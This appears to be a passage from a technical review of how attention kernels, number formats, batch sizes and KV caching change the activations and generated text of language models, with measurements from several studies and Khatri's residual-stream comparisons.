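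The scores in this example are whole numbers that bf16 can represent exactly, but in a real model, eager attention also rounds the scores. Between 16 and 32, bf16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a score by up to 0.0625 and its exponential by about 6%. FlashAttention avoids this error, but each rescaling adds a much smaller fp32 error. Tile size also affects the order of additions, so fused kernels with different tile sizes can give different results.

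### Measured errors of fused attention

In *Is Flash Attention Stable?* (2024), the best-known warning about FlashAttention's accuracy, Golden, Hsia and colleagues reimplemented the algorithm so that they could choose the number format of each step, and checked their version against the original kernel. They then measured its error on random queries, keys and values, using standard attention in fp64 as the reference. In bf16, its largest error was about ten times that of standard attention.

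Two later comparisons found the opposite. *FlashAttention-3* (2024) tested fp16 kernels on random inputs with a much larger random term added to 0.1% of entries. Volodichev and colleagues tested their own bf16 kernels, adapted from FlashAttention-2, on random inputs and on queries, keys and values captured from four layers of Qwen3-8B, with 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

| Experiment | Measure | Fused attention | Standard attention |
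|---|---|---|---|
| Golden and colleagues, bf16 | largest error | about 10 times standard | |
| *FlashAttention-3*, fp16 | root mean squared error | 0.00019 | 0.00032 |
| Volodichev and colleagues, bf16 | mean absolute error, worst condition | 0.00048 | 0.0035 |

All three experiments measured the output of attention in isolation. Golden and colleagues suspected the rescaling step because the deviation grew with the length of the text and shrank with larger tiles. That pattern would make sense if their bf16 version also rounded the running sums to bf16 after every tile. Kernels that keep these sums in fp32 would largely avoid the problem, and *FlashAttention-3* attributes its lower error to keeping the softmax results in fp32. This difference in rounding may explain why the experiments disagree, although the check against the original kernel is evidence against that explanation. The experiments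 also used different measures, and a maximum can depend on a single entry. The test on Qwen3-8B is the most relevant to captured activations because it includes real inputs from a language model.

*Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) tested a fused kernel that does keep its running state in bf16, on AMD's neural processing units. The test used the dimensions of GPT-2 Small, 2,048 tokens, and random queries, keys and values with a standard deviation between 0.25 and 4. Compared with fp32 attention, the mean absolute error rose from 0.0001 at the smallest standard deviation to 0.0883 at the largest. The paper links this to the greater variance of the scores, but the outputs also grow. At a small standard deviation, attention averages over nearly all the values, which mostly cancel, while at a large one it selects one or a few large values. By a rough calculation,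 the relative error is a few per cent in both cases.

Newer kernels introduce other differences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that FlashAttention-4, a kernel for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, approximates the exponential with polynomials instead of using the hardware's exponential unit. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) compared FlashAttention-4 and a new variant with an fp32 reference at lengths of up to 32,768 tokens. The outputs and gradients of both differed from the reference by no more than 0.01 plus 1% of the reference value. At the longest length, without a causal mask, the relative L2 error of the query gradient was 0.0147 for the variant and 0.0024 for FlashAttention-4.

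With 4-bit numbers, the precision of the inputs can affect the attention output more than the choice of kernel does. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) tested a single block of an 8-billion-parameter model. Low-precision queries, keys and values gave a relative L2 error of 0.36 in the attention output, even with ordinary bf16 attention. On the same inputs, the low-precision attention kernel added an error of only 0.02.

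None of these experiments compared residual streams captured from a whole model under eager and fused attention. Khatri compared captured residual streams, but varied the batch size and number format within one software environment.

### Biased rounding and failed training runs

Small kernel errors can accumulate during training, since each update changes the weights for the next. Golden and colleagues trained a text-to-image model with standard attention and with FlashAttention, and the weights drifted apart. This drift was two to five times smaller than that caused by low-precision training, so their results don't show that FlashAttention makes training unstable.

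Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, studied a small GPT-2 model whose loss suddenly exploded during bf16 training with FlashAttention. The loss still exploded when they processed the whole sequence as one tile, so tiling and rescaling were not the cause. Computing only the product of the exponentials and the values in fp32 prevented the explosion.

Qiu and Yao traced the problem to rounding errors that tended to have the same sign. If two keys tie for the highest score, both exponentials are exactly 1, so the kernel adds their values without scaling them down. Suppose both values are bf16 numbers between −2 and −4, where the spacing is 1/64. Their sum is a multiple of 1/64 between −4 and −8, where the spacing is 1/32, so it often falls exactly halfway between two bf16 numbers. A small negative contribution from any other token then makes the sum round to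 the more negative number. In their example, −4.70399 becomes −4.71875.

Errors of this kind don't average out over many tokens. In the GPT-2 training runs, they biased the gradients and repeatedly pushed the weights in similar directions. Qiu and Yao prevented the failure by changing the number subtracted from tied scores so that every exponential stayed below 1. They did not test how much the bias changes the activations of a finished model.

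Chen and colleagues (2026) found a different failure while training a 450-million-parameter model with FlashAttention-3. Training looked normal for 25 billion tokens, then the gradient norm grew a thousandfold. The final loss was 0.2 nats higher than with fp32 attention. The excess gradient almost disappeared when they recomputed the backward pass of two attention layers in fp32 and left every forward activation bitwise unchanged.

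Part of the error began in the forward pass. The kernel rounds the scaled maximum score, then scales each score and subtracts that maximum in one operation that rounds only once. The highest score therefore leaves a small remainder instead of zero, and its exponential isn't exactly 1. If the scaled maximum is near 50,000, adjacent fp32 numbers are 0.0039 apart and the exponential can be wrong by more than 0.1%. Near 10, the error is about 4,000 times smaller. After 33.6 billion tokens, typical scores in the two affected layers had reached about 13,000 and 51,000, but they stayed below 10 in models trained with accurate gradients.

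Correcting the forward pass stopped the blow-up but left large errors in the gradients. In exact arithmetic, the gradients for one query's scores add up to zero, so a component shared by all the keys has no effect on the query's gradient. Rounding the score gradients to bf16 leaves a small nonzero sum, which multiplies the shared component. In one example, four keys share a coordinate of 65,536, and the query's gradient in that coordinate is −24 instead of 0.

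The table gives the median relative L2 error of the query gradient on eight sets of attention inputs captured from the two affected layers.

| Attention method | Error in the query gradient |
|---|---|
| Qiu and Yao's released code | 1,307% |
| Unmodified FlashAttention-3 | 773% |
| FlashAttention-3 with a corrected forward pass | 219% |
| Chen and colleagues' corrected gradients | 0.34% |
| fp32 attention | 0.38% |

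These are extreme cases, since the inputs come from layers where training had already gone wrong. Copying activations in a forward pass doesn't involve gradients, but some interpretability methods use gradients to estimate how much an activation affects the output. Accurate forward activations don't guarantee accurate gradients.

### Back ends that compute a different function

According to *Attention backends*, all the attention implementations in Transformers perform the same computation, but the page warns of an exception when researchers add recording code by registering their own attention function under a new name. If they don't also register a mask function under that name, the library passes no mask to the attention layers. Tokens can then attend to padding or to later tokens, with no error message, unless the custom function itself enforces the causal rule, the padding mask and any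 other limits. If the function uses SDPA, registering the existing SDPA mask function under the new name prevents this.

Back ends also expect different kinds of masks. Eager attention adds the mask to the scores, so a full mask, with an entry for every query-key pair, must use 0 for "may attend" and minus infinity for "may not attend". SDPA accepts either this format or true and false, while FlashAttention takes only the ordinary padding mask. A common mistake is to pass 1 and 0 as floating-point numbers. If two keys have equal scores and the second should be hidden, this mask adds 1 to the first score and 0 to the second, so the weights become 0.73 and 0.27 instead of 1 and 0.

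Some arguments have no effect under certain back ends. According to an older note in Hugging Face's GPTBigCode documentation, only the eager implementation applies "head_mask", which switches off selected attention heads. A researcher who used this argument with a fused kernel to test a head's importance would have found no change, and might have concluded that the head didn't matter.

Kernels may also lack features that only some models use. Gemma 2 uses soft-capping, which replaces each score *s* with *c* tanh(*s*/*c*) to keep it between −*c* and *c*. If the scores for two keys are 60 and 50, soft-capping with *c* = 50 changes them to 41.7 and 38.1, which raises the weight on the second key from 0.00005 to 0.027. A sliding window, which limits each token to the most recent keys, is harder to check because leaving it out changes nothing until a text is longer than the window. The kernels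 from Volodichev and colleagues support neither feature, so layers that use either one run the model's default attention instead.

The causal rule becomes ambiguous when there are fewer queries than keys, as when a model processes two new tokens after three cached ones. The first new token should attend to four keys and the second to five. This requires aligning the causal mask with the bottom-right corner of the table, as Volodichev and colleagues do. If a kernel aligns it with the top-left corner instead, the first new token attends to only one key and the second to only two.

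Finally, back ends follow different rules for fully masked rows, so the vectors at padding positions can differ between them.

### How requesting attention weights changes the run

A fused kernel never stores the attention weights, so a hook can't copy them. The Transformers option "output_attentions" returns the weights, but using it can change the kernel. According to an older documentation note in Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, SDPA doesn't support this option, so the library falls back to eager attention with a warning. In *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*, a user of the speech model Whisper found that its SDPA and FlashAttention classes reject the option instead, so word-level timestamps seemed to work only with eager attention. This behaviour may differ between library versions.

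If the library falls back to eager attention, the input to the first attention block stays the same, but the block's output rounds differently. Every later layer then receives a slightly different residual stream, even if the researcher wants the weights of only one layer. If a researcher captures residual streams with SDPA and later repeats the run to collect attention weights, the weights come from a slightly different computation than the residual streams.

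Recomputing the weights separately avoids this. In one method that Volodichev and colleagues tested, SDPA produces each layer's output, and separate code recomputes the weights from the same queries and keys. The code keeps only summary statistics and discards the weights before the next layer, which saves memory. Storing the full weights of every layer in Qwen3-8B would take 152 GiB for an 8,400-token text.

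If only a few weights are needed, the log-sum-exp is enough to recover them. The weight on key *j* for query *i* is

$$p_{ij} = e^{s_{ij} - \mathrm{LSE}_i}$$

In the tiled example, the log-sum-exp is 5 + ln 1.2034 = 5.185, so the weight on the key with score 3 is e³⁻⁵·¹⁸⁵ = 0.1125, as before. Volodichev and colleagues look up such weights with a separate kernel, which doesn't change the model's output. It can run after any attention kernel that stores the log-sum-exp.

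Their full system also computes statistics such as the entropy of the attention weights during the attention pass. On Qwen3-8B, collecting the statistics for five published hallucination detectors made a forward pass take 16% longer at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% longer at 35,000. The system never switches to eager attention, but it runs the response tokens through its own kernel and the prompt tokens through SDPA, so turning the statistics on can slightly change the response activations.

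Recomputed attention weights can differ from those the model used. In the accuracy test, the mean error in a query's largest weight was 0.0043 for the eager path and 0.00000015 for the fused kernel. But if eager attention produced the output, the model multiplied the values by the less accurate, rounded weights, so those weights explain its activations.

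## What changes when activations are captured during generation?

The differences described so far can all arise in a single pass over a finished text. Generation takes many passes, and all but the first usually process only one new token per text. A hook therefore captures the activations in pieces, and the GPU computes most of those pieces with kernels suited to very small inputs. The text itself can also vary, because each pass produces the next token and a small numerical difference can change which token that is.

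### The cache, step by step

Suppose a model reads a prompt of five tokens and generates three more. During prefill, every attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for each of tokens 1 to 5, and stores the keys and values. The logits (output scores) at token 5 determine token 6.

The next pass contains only token 6. Each attention head computes its query, key and value, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all six keys. With *d*ₕ coordinates per query, the head's output is

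$$o_6 = \sum_{j=1}^{6} \frac{e^{q_6 \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{6} e^{q_6 \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_h}}}\; v_j$$

The queries of tokens 1 to 5 don't appear in this formula, so the cache doesn't need to hold them. The pass for token 7 uses the same formula with seven keys.

Without a cache, the model would process tokens 1 to 6 to choose token 7, and tokens 1 to 7 to choose token 8. Including the first pass over tokens 1 to 5, that makes 18 token positions, compared with 7 with the cache. In exact arithmetic, the recomputed keys and values equal the stored ones, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones in a causal decoder. If attention ran in both directions, token 6 would change token 3's vector in the first layer, which would change token 3's key in the second layer and make the stored copy out of date.

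In the forum post *Model.generate use_cache=True generates different results than use_cache=False*, a user found that turning the cache on changed the scores from the second generated token onwards. A difference should begin there because the first generated token comes from the prefill, which is the same computation either way, and the second comes from the first pass that reads the cache.

### Why a cached pass rounds differently

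A decode step gives the matrix kernels far fewer rows than a full pass does, so it can change the rounding, just as a smaller batch can.

Attention is also computed differently during generation. When there are many queries, each GPU core usually takes a group of them and works through all their keys in order. A decode step has only one query per head for each text, so this design would leave most cores idle when the cache is long. As Thinking Machines explains, kernels therefore often split the keys and values among several cores and combine the partial results, a method called split-KV. With four splits, each core handles 250 keys when there are 1,000 and 300 when there are 1,200, so the grouping shifts as the text grows. Fixing the size of each split instead of the number keeps the order of additions the same. For example, with a fixed size of 256, 1,000 keys are split into groups of 256,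 256, 256 and 232.

Some kernels also process cached keys separately from new ones. Suppose the cache holds 80 keys, the pass adds 48, and the kernel works in blocks of 32. The kernel uses three blocks for the cached keys and two for the new ones, with the last block of each half full. A full pass over the same 128 keys uses four blocks instead of five. Writing the new keys into the cache before attention begins removes this difference.

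Serving programs may also split a long prompt across several passes, which is called chunked prefill. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example from the serving program SGLang, with two prompts of 6,000 tokens and a limit of 8,192 tokens per pass. The first pass takes all of one prompt and 2,192 tokens of the other, so the split point in the second prompt depends on the length of the first. SGLang's deterministic mode moves the split point to a multiple of 2,048.

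Rounding in a key or value also has a longer-lasting effect than rounding elsewhere. Once the model has stored a slightly different key for token 6, it uses that key when computing attention for every later token.

Using the cache can change the logits even in a tiny model. In *Why if use cache in gpt2 model from transformers, the logits are different*, a user ran five tokens through GPT-2 in one pass, then ran three tokens and added the other two with the cache. The last token's logits were not exactly equal in the two runs, and someone pointed out in reply that floating-point results rarely are.

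In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) compared cached and uncached generation with Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, using 600 school mathematics problems per model and 32 steps. They measured the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, *p* and *q*, which is the average of log(*p*/*q*) weighted by *p* and is zero when the distributions are equal.

| Model | KL divergence, fp16 | KL divergence, fp32 | Changed tokens, fp16 | Changed tokens, fp32 |
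|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.113 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.15% | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.122 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.14% | 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.112 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.03% | 0 |

The fp32 results are good evidence that the two methods compute the same function. The paper's headline claim is much harder to accept. In its main fp16 experiment, all 31,500 pairs of runs diverged, and the mean KL divergence was above 10, about a hundred times the values in the table. The cosine similarity between cached and uncached hidden states was 0.49 in Llama's first layer and 0.015 in Mistral's, although the paper puts the fp16 error of a dot product at 0.036%. An error of that size can't make two vectors nearly orthogonal in one layer. The two runs were probably processing different tokens or positions. If so, these numbers don't measure rounding in the cache.

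Khatri's fp32 runs, which all used a cache, fit the table better. When the batch size changed, activations at generated tokens matched to within rounding error but were rarely bit-identical.

### Matching vectors to tokens

A hook fires once per pass, so in the example it fires three times. The last row of the table shows a separate pass over the finished text.

| Pass | Hook output with cache | Hook output without cache | Token chosen |
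|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | [1, 5, *d*] | [1, 5, *d*] | 6 |
| After token 6 | [1, 1, *d*] | [1, 6, *d*] | 7 |
| After token 7 | [1, 1, *d*] | [1, 7, *d*] | 8 |
| Finished text in one pass | [1, 8, *d*] | [1, 8, *d*] | none needed |

Joining the three cached outputs gives seven vectors for eight tokens. Token 8 has no activation because generation stopped before the model processed it. The example loop in Hugging Face's *Caching* likewise adds the tenth generated token to the text and ends without processing it. A script that overwrites its stored tensor each time the hook fires keeps only the vector for token 7.

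Hidden states captured during generation are also easy to match to the wrong token, off by one position. According to Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the generate function returns hidden states as one element per generated token, each with one tensor per layer. The element for token 6 comes from the forward pass that produced token 6, so its last vector belongs to token 5. Token 6's own vector is in the next element.

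The same mistake may explain a complaint in *Logits from generate and model call different*. The user compared the logits from generation with those from a single pass over the prompt and response, but the pseudocode starts the second set at the index equal to the prompt's length. For a five-token prompt, that is index 5, the position of token 6, where the logits predict token 7. The logits that predict token 6, the first generated token, are at index 4. Unless the user's full code corrects this offset, the two sets would disagree badly even in exact arithmetic.

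Texts in a batch end at different times. The Transformers library keeps feeding padding tokens to the finished texts until the last one ends, and the hook records the activations for those tokens too.

### Prefixes that never reach the hook

Serving programs keep cached keys and values between requests. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) describes how SGLang searches a tree of earlier token sequences before each prefill and reuses the longest matching prefix. If two prompts of 120 tokens share their first 100, the second prefill may process only the last 20. A hook then returns a tensor of shape [1, 20, *d*], and the vector at index 0 belongs to token 101. An issue about vLLM, reposted by Good First Issue, also describes the attention back end returning hidden states only for the uncached part.

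In the extreme case, where the same prompt is sent repeatedly, a user discussing SGLang's *fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect* (2025) reports that the prompt's hidden states shrink to the shape [1, *d*]. The server presumably has to process the last prompt token again to obtain scores for the next token. A script that reads only index −1 would still get the right vector, but one that averages over the prompt would average over a single token without raising an error. In LMCache's *Hidden states*, partial captures are stored with a token offset that gives the new rows' position in the full sequence.

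Reuse affects the captured numbers as well as their shapes. The reused keys and values keep the rounding from the request that first computed them, which may have run in a different-sized batch. In vLLM, a researcher can prevent reuse for a single request by giving it a unique "salt". According to vLLM's *prefix caching*, the salt is part of the hash that identifies the first block of tokens. Each later block's hash includes the previous block's hash, so a new salt prevents every match.

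vLLM also has its own extraction system, which avoids hooks. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that it stores hidden states in the same paged memory as the KV cache, so that prefix caching can stay on. An earlier method had to turn it off. The post lists chunked prefill among the features this design makes possible, but vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* now tells users to disable it. By default the system saves prompt tokens only, with an option to include generated ones.

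None of these systems guarantees that a vector belongs to the expected text. One SGLang bug report describes batches in which the prompt's hidden states were attached to the wrong outputs. The same code worked with a single text.

### Counting on from a padded prompt

Padding in the prompt also affects the mask and position id of every decode step. If the five-token prompt has three pads on its left, the cache has eight slots, and the mask for the next pass should have nine entries, three zeros followed by six ones. If the script omits this mask, token 6 can attend to the pads' stored keys, even if the script masked the pads during prefill.

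The position id of token 6 should be 5, since the real prompt tokens have positions 0 to 4. But the library's default starts from the number of slots in the cache, which gives 8. If a script numbers the prompt from the mask and lets the library number the generated tokens, token 6 ends up four positions after token 5 instead of one. Rotary embeddings don't cancel this gap.

Some versions of Transformers also use a cache position, which is easy to confuse with the position id. According to *cache explanation*, a copy of a Hugging Face page, the cache position counts pads too, so the correct cache position for token 6 is 8. The example loop on an older version of Hugging Face's page increased the cache position manually at every step, but the current example omits it.

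Mistakes in a generation loop can look like a fault in the cache. In *Significant generation degradation and repetition loops when enabling KV-cache for Qwen3-VL*, a user reported that the model began repeating itself with the cache on, and a reply blamed the user's handwritten loop. In *Outputs change if re-using KVCache (past_key_values) for model.forward and generation*, a reply attributed changed answers to 16-bit rounding. Rounding can change an answer, but the exchange doesn't rule out a wrong mask or position. Repeating the comparison in fp32 would help distinguish rounding from an input error, because the effect of an input error would remain.

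### Lossy caches

Everything said so far about equality assumes that the cache returns what the model stored. Some caches save memory by keeping less.

A quantised cache stores each number with only a few bits. If the 16 levels of a 4-bit cache are evenly spaced from −3 to 3, they are 0.4 apart, and a key coordinate of 1.25 becomes 1.4. The rounding error can be up to 0.2, while bf16 rounds a number near 1.25 by at most 0.004. Other caches discard tokens, such as the sliding-window cache in Transformers, which drops an old token whenever a new one arrives.

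Discarding tokens the model would have attended to changes the function. Quantisation is less clear-cut because its error is also a kind of rounding. But it is a deliberate step that the full pass doesn't contain, and running every other operation in fp32 wouldn't remove its error, so it is best to treat it as a change of function when comparing captures. If the software quantises the keys only after the prefill has used them, the prompt's activations stay the same and the difference begins at token 6.

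### How rounding becomes different text

Greedy decoding always chooses the token with the highest logit. Suppose that after "Time flies" the logits are 10.0625 for "fast" and 10 for "by". These are adjacent bf16 numbers, and if all other tokens have negligible probability, they give probabilities of 51.6% and 48.4%. At another batch size, the first logit may come out one step lower and the second one step higher, and the model then chooses "by". If no logit moves by more than ε, the choice can change only when the gap between the top two is at most 2ε. Most gaps are far larger than that, so runs usually generate the same tokens for a while before they diverge.

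The vectors at "flies" still differ only by rounding, so a researcher can compare them. From the next pass on, the runs process different text. If both runs continue with "when", they have the same fourth token, but its activations differ because it attends to a different third token. A researcher can therefore compare activations at a position only if the whole text up to and including that position matches.

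Thinking Machines generated 1,000 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different answers. The first 102 tokens were the same in all of them, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. LMSYS ran 50 trials per condition on Qwen3-8B and got up to 18 different outputs per condition in normal mode, but only one per condition in deterministic mode.

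A fixed random seed doesn't prevent divergence when the model samples, because rounding can change which token a given random number selects. If the program draws 0.51 and "fast" has the range from 0 to 0.516, it picks "fast". If rounding has cut the top of that range to 0.484, the program picks "by" from the same draw.

### Greedy decoding across hardware and batch sizes

Yuan and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on text divergence in a June 2025 paper that also appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They used vLLM to test four models on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. The two reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, could generate up to 32,768 tokens, and the other two up to 2,048. Each model ran in bf16, fp16 and fp32 under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types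 (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

The table gives standard deviations across the 12 configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. The figure for length is the standard deviation for each problem, averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy (points): bf16 | fp16 | fp32 | Length (tokens): bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |
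| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 | 0 |

The abstract's "up to 9% variation in accuracy" is thus a standard deviation, so the range across configurations must be wider. With 30 problems, each answer is worth 3.3 points, so 9.15 points corresponds to nearly three problems. The small benchmark may also explain why fp16 did worse than bf16 for one model. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the first model's answers in the table diverged on over 90% of the problems in bf16 and on 2.2% in fp32.

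Rounding is more likely to change at least one token in a longer answer. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, about 5% of 500-token answers would diverge, compared with 63% of 10,000-token answers. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two candidate tokens in reasoning models often have nearly equal probabilities. In one bf16 example, a run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first run's probabilities imply a logit gap of 0.125, which is one bf16 step for numbers between 16 and 32.

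To measure numerical noise before the generated texts diverge, the group calculated how much the probability of the chosen token varied across configurations. It varied more with four GPUs than with two, more at small batch sizes than at large ones, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. They attribute the effect of GPU count to parallel work, which allows additions to happen in more orders. This is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

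All of these measurements concern outputs. Activations can differ even when the answer stays the same, because many differences are too small to change a token. They can also be close at the point where answers diverge, since one bf16 step in a logit can be enough to change the token.

### Re-encoding a finished transcript

A researcher can avoid text divergence by generating the text once, saving its token ids, and running the whole sequence through the model in a single pass under each configuration. In the eight-token example, the hook then returns a tensor of shape [1, 8, *d*], which includes the vector for token 8 that generation never computed. In vLLM, the researcher can do this by submitting the transcript as a prompt and requesting one new token, the setting Schmitt-Ulms recommends for extraction.

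The saved ids matter because encoding the printed text again may not reproduce them. A model can generate "flies" as two tokens even if the tokenizer would encode it as one. Hugging Face's example loop also removes special tokens when it prints the result, so encoding that text again would leave them out.

In an ordinary causal decoder with correct masks, correct positions and a lossless cache, re-encoding the finished text gives the same activations as generation, up to rounding. They usually won't match bit for bit, for the reasons given above. Reinforcement learning offers indirect evidence of how close they are, because one program generates text token by token and another processes the finished text to train the model. Thinking Machines compared the two programs' log-probabilities in a training run that corrected for the mismatch. The KL divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional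 spikes. It was exactly zero once the two programs gave bitwise identical results. The comparison covers token probabilities rather than activations, and part of the gap may come from other differences between the programs.

In some models, activations captured during generation can differ from those captured in a fresh pass over the same text. With dynamic rotary scaling, a long generation can cross the length at which the rotation speeds change. The cache then still holds earlier keys rotated at the old speeds, while a fresh pass rotates every key at the new speeds. Capacity limits in mixture-of-experts models can also cause a mismatch.

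Re-encoding also leaves out any interventions the researcher made during generation. If a hook added a vector to the residual stream to steer the answer, the new pass has to add the same vector at the same positions. Otherwise it records the unmodified model's activations on text that the modified model generated.

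## How far apart are two extraction runs in practice?

Most of the measurements so far concern a model's outputs or a single operation inside it. Khatri compared captured residual-stream vectors directly, then tested whether the differences between runs affected probes. These results are the most complete measurements of how batch size and number format affect stored activations.

### The runs

Khatri used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with 10,662 review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, 5,159 text messages from a spam collection, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA as inputs. The plan was to run each model on each text in nine configurations, covering every pairing of batch size (4, 8 or 16) and precision (fp32, fp16 or bf16). After the prompt, the model generated 20 tokens by greedy decoding with a KV cache. Khatri stored vectors from four depths for the last prompt token and generated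 tokens 5, 10 and 20.

Gemma overflowed in fp16, so the results exclude its fp16 runs. Most of the other runs used an Nvidia L4 GPU. The two 8-billion-parameter models didn't fit in the L4's memory in fp32, so their fp32 runs used an A100.

### Distances at the last prompt token

At the last prompt token, both runs have processed the same text, so their activations should differ only by rounding error. The table gives the median relative L2 distance between runs that differ only in batch size.

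| Model | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.0017 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 0.0013 | 0.010 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0000005 | excluded | 0.0049 |

In bf16, then, changing the batch size moves a vector by about 0.5% to 1.3% of its length. Cosine similarity would barely register this.

Unlike Llama's and Qwen's, Gemma's fp32 vectors were never bitwise identical between runs, but a typical entry differed by only about 33 representable fp32 numbers. Gemma also ran on a different GPU, so the experiment can't show whether the model or the GPU explains why it differed from Llama and Qwen.

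The bf16 distances are about eight times the fp16 ones, with ratios of 7.8 for Llama and 7.7 for Qwen. This factor is expected because fp16 has three more mantissa bits, which make its numbers 2³ = 8 times as closely spaced. Consistent with this, a typical entry in both models moved by three steps of the format used. In bf16 it moved by 196,608 fp32 steps, with each bf16 step spanning 65,536, and in fp16 it moved by 24,576, with each fp16 step spanning 8,192.

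This is good evidence that the differences come from rounding, because a wrong mask or position id would change the vectors by roughly the same amount in either format. All the 16-bit runs also used the same GPU, so hardware can't explain the ratio.

Gemma's typical entry moved by four bf16 steps, more than in the other models, yet Gemma had the smallest relative L2 distance. A few very large entries probably explain this. They make up most of the vector's L2 norm, so the relative distance is small if they change by a smaller fraction than the typical entry does.

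Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide an independent check on these sizes in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, which compares the final token's hidden state on 50 school mathematics problems. In TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), changing the batch size from 1 to 8 gave a relative distance of 0.0127, close to the bf16 value for Llama-3.1-8B. Switching between bf16 and fp16 gave 0.0105 in TinyLlama and 0.0219 in Qwen2.5-3B, so the same change can produce about twice the distance in one model as in another.

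### Batch size compared with number format

For Gemma, changing the batch size in bf16 moved the vectors further (0.0049) than switching from fp32 to bf16 at a fixed batch size (0.0044). This can happen because the distance between two bf16 runs includes the rounding errors of both, while the distance from fp32 to bf16 includes those of only one bf16 run.

If two runs have unrelated errors of length *e*, the distance between them is about √2 *e*. For Gemma, that would be 1.41 × 0.0044 = 0.0062. The measured distance is smaller, which suggests the runs share part of their error. Some operations round the same way at every batch size.

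The two larger models show the same order, with 0.013 against 0.010 for Llama and 0.010 against 0.0085 for Qwen. Their fp32 runs used a different GPU, so Khatri relies only on the comparison in one model, Gemma, where the margin is 11%. The change of GPU probably has little effect on these distances, because two GPUs that both compute in full fp32 should differ by roughly fp32 rounding error, which is thousands of times smaller than 0.01. This would not hold if the A100 had used the less precise TF32 mode.

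### Direction and depth

In each of the 224 cases that Khatri tested outside fp32, the activations from batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were all about equally far apart. If a larger batch pushed activations steadily in one direction, the distance from 4 to 16 would be the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. At the prompt, predicting equal distances gave a median error of 1.5%, while predicting the sum gave an error of 50%. Each batch size produces its own pattern of rounding errors, so choosing two similar batch sizes doesn't bring the runs closer together.

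The differences also grew little with depth. The median growth was 1% per block, and the deeper recording points were typically 1.6 times as noisy as the one after the third block (range 1.1 to 6.4). Growth of 10% per block would have multiplied the distance by about 16 between the third and last blocks of Llama. The length of the vector and the length of the text together explained only about 5% of the variation in distance.

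### Neighbours change before the overall arrangement does

Linear CKA, which compares the overall arrangement of two sets of vectors, was at least 0.995 at the prompt for every comparison. A nearest-neighbour test was more sensitive. For each text, Khatri found the ten texts with the closest activations in each run, then divided the number of texts on both lists by the number on at least one. If nine of the ten neighbours match, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82. The average overlap was 0.95 in bf16 and 0.99 in fp16, and the lowest value was 0.70. If one text in four had one neighbour replaced, the average would be about 0.95.

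The two measures differ because a neighbour list depends on small differences in distance. If the tenth and eleventh neighbours are at distances of 5.00 and 5.01, a slight movement can swap them without affecting the overall arrangement of the activations. Lists of five neighbours were accordingly less stable (94.2% overlap) than lists of fifty (95.9%). Methods that cluster activations or classify a text by its nearest neighbours are therefore more sensitive to rounding than CKA suggests.

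Rotating one run's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible still left a 1.6% mismatch in bf16, so the noise isn't just a rotation. The noise was also largest along the directions in which the activations vary most, with a rank correlation of 0.88 between data variance and noise variance across the 50 leading directions. This matters for probes because rounding errors aren't confined to directions that carry no information.

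### From rounding to different text

The extraction hadn't stored the token ids, so Khatri recovered the tokens at the recorded positions from the saved logits to check whether two runs had generated the same text. The table gives the share of texts whose tokens differed between two runs.

| Difference between the runs | First generated token | Token 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, fp32 | 0% | 0% |
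| Batch size, fp16 | 0.36% | 3.6% |
| Batch size, bf16 | 2.1% | 25% |
| fp32 and fp16 | 0.36% | 4.7% |
| fp32 and bf16 | 2.6% | 32% |
| bf16 and fp16 | 2.9% | 30% |

By token 20, the bf16 batch-size result was 21% for Llama, 27% for Gemma and 28% for Qwen. In fp32, no recorded token changed in any of the 5,610 comparisons for each model.

The same factor of eight appears in the chance that a token changes. If every token were equally likely to change, the 25% in bf16 would correspond to a chance of about 1.4% per token, and the 3.6% in fp16 to about 0.18%. This makes sense if small gaps between the top two tokens' scores are equally common at every size, because an error one-eighth as large can then reverse only one-eighth as many near-ties. The ratio is about 6 for Llama alone and 9 for Qwen alone.

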